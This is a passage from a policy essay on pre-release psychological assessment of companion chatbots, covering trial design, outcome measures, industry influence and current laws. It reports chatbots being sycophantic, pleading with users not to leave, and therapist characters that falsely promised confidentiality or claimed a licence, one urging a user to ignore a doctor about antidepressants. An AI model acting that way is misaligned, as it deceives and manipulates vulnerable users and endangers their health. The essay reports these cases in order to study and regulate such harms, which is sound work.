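Someone also has to decide which changes call for a new assessment. A rule that required one only when a product's name changed would have missed both the GPT-4o update and the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues observed. Four of the 30 events in Do and colleagues' study were changes to the underlying model while the companion stayed available. When Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2, users complained that characters had lost their old personalities.

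A workable rule might scale the amount of testing to the size of the change. At $220 a run, a company could test an update with VERA-MH every week for about $11,000 a year. It would run a new trial if the scores changed by more than chance would explain, or if it added a feature likely to affect relationships, such as memory, a voice or a romantic mode. Opening the product to a younger age group, as Facebook did when it admitted high-school students, should also require a new trial. The company should compare each update with the last version that went through a trial, because many small changes could otherwise add up to a very different product without triggering a new trial.

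### Trials with minors and people in crisis

The people most likely to be harmed, such as adolescents and anyone with suicidal thoughts, are the hardest to include in a trial because the product may harm them during it. If a company leaves them out, its trial may show only that the product is safe for people who were at little risk.

Developers can reduce some of the risk by testing a model on simulated users before real people try it. ImpactBench found that when the simulated user was a teenager rather than an adult, models were 20 percentage points less likely to give emotional support without signs of building dependence. A developer who saw this result should fix the model before any teenager tries it. Trials could then start with adults and move to older adolescents who already use a similar product, so that taking part adds little to their existing risk.

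A trial with people in crisis can be ethical if experts do not know which of two versions is better, and neither is worse than what the participants would otherwise use. For example, a company could compare two ways of offering a crisis line, with clinicians on call to step in. Giving half the participants a sycophantic model to measure the harm it does would be unethical.

Consent is harder to get for minors because research with children normally requires a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. Many young people who confide in chatbots tell nobody about it, and they may not want to ask a parent to sign a form. A trial limited to families who talk openly about chatbots could make the product look safer than it is. An ethics board can sometimes waive parental permission for low-risk research, which might cover a survey about sleep and mood but probably not a trial of a new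 romantic companion chatbot.

### Which outcome counts as harm

Measuring loneliness or emotional dependence alone is not enough, since a chatbot could reduce loneliness by replacing friends, and some dependent users may be better off than they would be alone. Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, argue that earlier studies looked too much at symptoms and too little at how people manage day to day. They add that researchers have rarely checked for harms such as an inflated view of oneself. Standard questionnaires might miss this harm, because a user whose chatbot praises every idea might feel very good and score well.

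Even the most serious outcomes, such as suicides and hospital stays, are imperfect measures. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI notes that social and cultural influences strongly affect them, which makes them less objective than measures like heart attacks. They are still less open to interpretation than a mood scale.

The choice of outcome can decide whether a product passes. Suppose a new AI companion reduces average loneliness by 0.1 SD but raises the share of users who stop seeing their friends from 2 to 3 percent. A trial with 1,570 people per group would probably detect the benefit but would have less than a 50 percent chance of detecting the harm. Detecting the harm as reliably would take about 3,800 people per group. A company that planned its trial around average loneliness could honestly report the benefit without having detected the harm.

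Researchers running a pre-release trial should measure loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people, and decide in advance how much worsening in each would stop the release. The trial should be large enough to detect even the hardest to detect of the harms they want to rule out. They should report how many people got much worse as well as the average change. Whether a small benefit to many users can justify serious harm to a few is a moral question, and a company that decides it alone has a financial interest in the answer.

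## Whether assessment before release should be required

Developers can assess their chatbots voluntarily, or a law could require them to. A weak law would require a company to assess its chatbot and keep a record. A stronger one would also require it to publish the results, and a much stronger one would require it to prove to a regulator that the chatbot is safe before anyone uses it. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, argue that companies should have to prove safety first, but the laws they recommend are milder and would require companies to test their chatbots and be open about the results.

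The case for a legal duty rests on four claims.

- Serious psychological harm is plausible.
- Users can't judge the risk for themselves.
- Companies hold the data and gain from releasing the product.
- Correcting a product is slow once millions of people use it.

### Plausible harm and past panics

The evidence on sycophancy, manipulative farewells and withdrawal from friends is enough to make harm plausible. Critics reply that plausibility is a very low bar, and that earlier generations also thought new media were plausibly harmful. In 1941 the American doctor Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on film and radio. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and publishers adopted a strict censorship code that year. The researcher Carol Tilley later examined Wertham's papers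 and found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

These episodes are a strong argument against banning a medium on thin evidence, but a weaker one against requiring its producers to gather better evidence. For example, a good study of comics in 1954 might have spared publishers the Comics Code.

Companies can also be partly responsible for the lack of evidence. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points out that AI companies do much of the research on AI safety and have become less open about their results. If legislators wait for proof that only the companies can produce, the companies have little reason to produce it.

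A duty to assess products before release would cover even chess apps and spelling tutors if it applied wherever someone could imagine harm. A narrower test would require a specific mechanism of harm and some evidence that the product has it. A companion bot that remembers its users and begs them to stay would meet that test, unlike a spelling tutor.

### What users can judge

Hengesbach and Winters posed as an adult with anxiety and depression to test five popular therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. All five promised confidentiality, although the company's policies let it use what people write. The characters at first discouraged the user from stopping antidepressants abruptly, but two later supported tapering off the drugs under the chatbot's supervision, and one of those two encouraged the user to disregard their doctor's advice.

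Five conversations can't show how often chatbots drop their warnings later in a conversation, but they do show why a user would struggle to judge the risk. Even someone careful enough to read the privacy policy couldn't tell from the first ten minutes that this would happen. People also trust sycophantic models more, so their own experience may mislead them.

Someone could accept all this and still think that adults should decide for themselves whether to use a product. Adults are allowed to smoke and climb mountains, and a warning label restricts them less than a delayed release does. But a useful label needs information about the particular product, which requires testing it first. This objection therefore supports a duty to assess products and publish the results over a duty to get approval before release.

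Free speech is a harder problem in the United States. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It found that the state's studies showed at best a correlation between the games and aggression. In 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court continued to block the part of another California law that would have made companies assess the risks to children before launching new online features. The court thought this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because companies would have had to give opinions on whether content might harm children.

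The second ruling shows the legal risk in drafting a duty to assess chatbots. A law requiring a company to measure its users' sleep and loneliness would probably be easier to defend than one requiring it to say which replies are harmful, because it would call for facts about users instead of opinions about content. Companies could still argue that the measurements are a first step towards regulating what their chatbots say.

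### Company data and small developers

Outsiders often can't get the data they need. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes the experience of Ian Russell, whose 14-year-old daughter Molly died by suicide in 2017. He had her phone, but technology companies took years to give a British coroner the data about her last months.

Requiring companies to do the research would solve this problem, but the cost would be hardest on small developers. A trial that paid $100 to each of the 3,140 people needed to detect a 0.1 SD change in loneliness would cost $314,000 before salaries. That is a small fraction of a cent per ChatGPT user, about 58 cents per monthly Replika user, and $63 per user for an app with 5,000 users. A uniform rule could therefore drive out small developers and leave the market to the large companies, which critics trust least.

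Legislators could reduce the burden by requiring less testing for products with fewer users. Simulated conversations cost a few hundred dollars, so every developer could run them, while trials might be compulsory only above a million users. But a small app can be more dangerous to each of its users than a large one, so a better rule would also consider what the product does. A romantic companion offered to teenagers would then need a trial however few users it had. Small companies could pool their money to pay for trials.

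### Delay and rapid model changes

Waiting also has drawbacks. Suppose a law holds back a new chatbot for three months of testing. If the chatbot is good, people lose three months of its benefits, but if it is harmful and the company would otherwise have taken two years to correct it, the test prevents two years of harm.

Let p be the chance that the product is harmful, B the harm that a precaution prevents if it is, and C the cost of the precaution if it is not. The precaution is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

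p > C / (B + C)

If a month of harm is as bad as a month of benefit is good, the threshold is 3/27, or about 11 percent, assuming the test always catches a harmful product. If the test catches only half of harmful products, B falls to 12 and the threshold rises to 20 percent.

Suppose instead that the company would notice the fault and reverse it within a week, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. The test then prevents only a quarter of a month of harm, and the threshold is 92 percent. The case for delay is therefore strongest for harms that take years to notice, but a three-month test is also most likely to miss those harms.

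Delaying a release can prolong harm. OpenAI's October 2025 update greatly improved ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations about mental health, and a compulsory three-month wait would have kept people on the worse version. A sensible law would let companies release safety fixes, or restore an earlier version, without waiting.

Another objection is that companies update their models often. If every update needs a trial, companies will either stop improving their models or ignore the law. Requiring less testing for smaller changes would help, but the law would then have to define a substantial change, and companies will argue over the definition.

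### Minimum viable evidence

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) proposes a way to act before the evidence is conclusive. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, the paper describes a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and leave it to scientists who lack data and money. Good causal evidence then arrives too late, governments can't regulate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

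Scientists usually have to show that a technology causes harm before anyone tests a remedy. Orben and Matias want them to study harms and test remedies at the same time. Under their "minimum viable evidence" system, policymakers and researchers would set the amount of evidence needed to start testing remedies. Panels of the public, of affected communities or of experts (a "science court") could set that threshold case by case. The threshold would be lower if a company obstructed independent research, failed to support it or kept its own safety tests secret.

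Suppose parents report that their children see less of their friends after a companion bot gains long-term memory. A panel might ask for 200 consistent reports and one supporting experiment before ordering a trial that switches memory off for some users. If the company refused to disclose its own tests, 50 reports might be enough. The trial would test both the suspected cause and the remedy, because if children without the memory feature saw more of their friends, memory was probably part of the problem.

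A low threshold makes sense here because little is lost by running a trial like this if the suspicion is wrong (C is small in the formula above). The same 50 reports would be a poor reason to ban the product, because its satisfied users would lose far more from a ban.

The sliding threshold would also change a company's incentives. At present, the risk of disclosure in court discourages companies from studying their users. Under this proposal, keeping quiet would also have a disadvantage, because it would lower the threshold. But a company that ran no tests could say so and still count as transparent. The rule would work better if failing to test also lowered the threshold.

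Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harm, like those for polluted rivers and car crashes. Consumer Reports describes a related "bad if true" list, where possible harms would move up, down or off as evidence arrived. Reports tend to surge after a news story, so the number of reports would be a poor measure of how common a harm is. The list would be more useful for deciding what to study first.

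Their last model is green chemistry. An independent body ranks chemicals by how harmful they could be, which encourages manufacturers to develop safer ones. A similar body could rank chatbot features, perhaps placing near the top messages that plead with users not to leave. The comparison is imperfect because a chemical stays the same from year to year, while the effect of a memory feature depends on the AI model that uses it.

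This is a plan for reacting faster after release, and it would suit products already on sale. None of it requires assessment before release.

### Chatbots as medical products

Kleinman's proposal, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication, is much stricter. He wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and professional bodies to evaluate AI for mental health care by the standards they use for drugs and psychotherapy. He also wants human experts involved so that AI systems don't end up evaluating one another, which is a fair concern about benchmarks in which one model plays the patient and another grades the replies.

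The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI on 6 November 2025. It considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and what evidence the agency should ask for before and after approval. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any such device.

A chatbot counts as a medical device in American law only if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness. The Food and Drug Administration judges intent largely by what the maker claims. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so ChatGPT falls outside the rules even if millions of people use it as a therapist. Character.AI tells users that its therapist characters are not real professionals, but one that Hengesbach and Winters tested was described as licensed on its own page.

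Requiring assessment before release can penalise the more careful developer. Alison Darcy founded Woebot, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Her company had a safety committee chaired by an outside doctor, a head of monitoring with a doctorate, and staff to document every incident. Darcy supports such oversight but writes that when it becomes too slow and expensive, developers may be tempted to act as if no rules applied to them. Woebot shut down its app in June 2025, while general assistants with no such obligations kept growing.

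Darcy reports that the company detected no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million users. But at the American suicide rate, about 17 people in a group that size would die by suicide in a month, even if the app caused none of the deaths. So even with such an elaborate system, the company probably could not see most of what happened to its users.

Another contributor to the academy's publication, Daniel Barron, would regulate the task a system performs rather than AI as a whole. That works well for a tool that schedules appointments. A general assistant has no single task, so a regulator would have to start from what people foreseeably do with it, which now clearly includes confiding in it. A duty based on foreseeable use could require evidence that the assistant does not seriously harm people who confide in it, without requiring evidence that it treats depression.

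### Who should do the assessment

A company knows its product best and can test it most cheaply. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can also steer the results without fraud. It can leave unfavorable findings unpublished, fund academics whose methods tend to find no harm, or design a study that is likely to miss it.

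Their examples show how small the choices can be. In the trial in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook before the 2020 election, leaving appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The result was significant by the usual standard, but not after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Such adjustments are good practice, but Meta's researchers had used a much looser standard in an earlier paper on Facebook's benefits to well-being, and the effect on votes would have been significant by that standard.

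In a more recent project, Meta agreed to give four outside teams data on its teenage users but barred them from asking what posts those teenagers had seen. The teams therefore can't find out whether particular kinds of posts do harm, a question Meta's own researchers had studied.

Hiring academics does not remove the problem. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent, at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough to require disclosure under the journal's rules. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed these ties. Papers on mental health had such ties about as often as the rest.

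Having a tie to a company does not make a researcher biased, and some of these ties were collaborations on unrelated subjects. The best trials of social media also needed Meta's help, because only Meta could supply the users and the data. A ban on cooperation would leave the field with weaker evidence, and Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team don't want one. They propose independent ethical review of company experiments, public notice of those experiments while they are taking place, and perhaps a rule requiring companies to release internal research after a set period.

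For chatbots, it would make sense to split the work of assessment between the company and an outside body. The company would provide the product, the data and the money. The outside body would choose the assessors, approve the outcome measures and publish the plan before the trial begins. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. A regulator that did everything itself would need staff who understood each new model, and few governments have them.

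### What current laws require

The laws and proposals differ most in whether they demand any evidence before release.

| Law or proposal | Evidence before release | Safeguards | Reports or audits afterwards | Age rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No | Says it is AI, crisis protocol | Annual reports | None |
| California AB 1064 (vetoed) | In effect, for bots offered to children | Bars specified harmful behavior | No | No unsafe bots for children |
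| California SB 1119, Adam's Law | Risk assessment, if children may use the bot | Many, for children | Independent audits | Age checks |
| New York companion law | No | Says it is AI, crisis protocol | No | None |
| GUARD Act (2025 bill) | No | Says it is AI | No | No companions under 18 |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment of the most capable models | Says it is AI, bans harmful manipulation | Serious incidents | None |
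| EU Digital Services Act | Before critical new features on the largest platforms | Must reduce the risks found | Annual assessments and audits | None fixed |
| UK Online Safety Act | Before significant changes to covered services | Protections for children | Reports from larger services | Age checks for some content |
| Australia's social media age law | No | None | Official evaluation | No accounts under 16 |

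### California

California passed two bills on companion bots in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) explains that the law requires companies to disclose that the bot is AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users, and that it lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Newsom vetoed the other bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion bot to children unless the bot was "not foreseeably capable" of specified harmful conduct. He objected that this might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots, according to DLA Piper (2025). He had a point, because a language model can produce almost any text, and a failure in one conversation out of 100,000 is still foreseeable. The bill in effect allowed no failures, and setting a maximum failure rate would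 have answered his objection better. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed the veto on lobbying.

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion bot (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The assessment must cover severe psychological harm and describe what the company has done to reduce it. Most of the obligations begin on 1 July 2027.

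The law defines a companion bot as a system that can sustain a relationship and meet a user's social needs, so it probably covers some general assistants even though their makers claim no such purpose. This closes much of the gap in the FDA's approach. Companies must also turn off long-term memory for children by default, which fits the evidence that models are more sycophantic when they have a profile of the user.

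The bill may turn out to be weak as a requirement to produce evidence, though. According to an earlier summary on CalMatters, it called for companies to summarize the results of "any evaluation" of each harm. A company might satisfy that with simulated conversations, without following any real teenagers for even a month. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 1119* also kept the audit reports confidential, although it allowed the state to share them with qualified researchers. The bill's strength will depend largely on what the auditors accept as an adequate assessment.

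The assessment also covers only children. A company that bars minors has to check ages and explain how it does so, but it does not have to assess how its chatbot affects lonely adults.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies would have to alert parents to threats of self-harm. But according to Eichen and Leong, when the danger is credible and imminent, the company can either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or put the child directly in touch with a crisis line, so parents will not always learn of a crisis. This is close to a compromise between those who want parents told and those who fear that alerts would stop teenagers from confiding.

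OpenAI supported Adam's Law. AB 1709, signed the same day, met more resistance. It requires social media companies to either remove "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll, for users under 16 or bar those users entirely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the law's definition of "addictive" was so broad that it would amount to a full ban.

### Other American rules

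New York's law on companion bots took effect in November 2025 and resembles SB 243. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025.

Utah took a different approach the same year. A company accused of letting its mental health chatbot practise without a license can defend itself by showing that it followed a written safety policy, which must include testing before release. The law encourages testing without requiring it, which should work for companies that expect to be sued but does little about the rest.

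The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions nationwide and require companies to verify users' ages. A ban like this can be imposed without assessing the products, and it would stop researchers from learning whether a well-designed companion could help a lonely 16-year-old.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children before and after release. The orders require only answers, so a company that has done no testing can comply by saying so. If the commission publishes the answers, they could still show how common it is for companies to release chatbots without this testing.

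### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act bans systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. Developers of the most capable models must also assess "systemic" risks. The code of practice for these developers includes harmful manipulation among these risks, but focuses mainly on the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. A chatbot that gradually replaces someone's friends does not fit that description well. The American Academy's publication says the Act treats mental health applications as high-risk, but this is mainly true of those that already need outside approval as medical devices.

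The Digital Services Act comes closer to a psychological impact assessment. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess serious risks to users' mental well-being every year and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Outside auditors check their work.

The European Commission has already enforced a requirement to assess risks before release. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. After the Commission opened proceedings, TikTok suspended the rewards within days and promised in August to withdraw them from the EU permanently. A regulator can therefore enforce assessment before release without proving that anyone became addicted. The requirement is easier to apply to a chatbot inside Instagram than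 to a separate companion app, which may be too small to be covered or may not count as a platform.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess risks to children before making any significant change to their design. But a new service has three months after launch to complete its first assessment, and a popular chatbot could have millions of users by then. The Act covers chatbots on sites where users share characters they have made, but it may not cover private conversations with an assistant. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That change would not require anyone to study flattery or emotional dependence, because both are legal.

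### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Separate industry codes, in force since March 2026, require providers of companion bots to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm.

The first official figures measured compliance. By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15. Many children had several accounts, and a child can open a new one with a false date of birth, so the figure does not show how many children stopped using social media. It also does not measure sleep, loneliness or depression.

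The online safety regulator, eSafety, is following children and their parents for at least two years to study those effects. The study will be difficult because the limit began nationwide on the same day, leaving no region without it for comparison. The government could have started in a few randomly chosen areas, much as Facebook opened to one college after another.

Researchers can still compare children just below 16 with those just above it. If the younger group slept better than the older group after the limit began, but not before, the limit would be the likely reason. The comparison would understate the benefit if the older group also gained from having fewer friends online. Researchers should also ask both groups how much they talk to chatbots, because a teenager who loses access to Instagram may spend the time with a companion bot instead.
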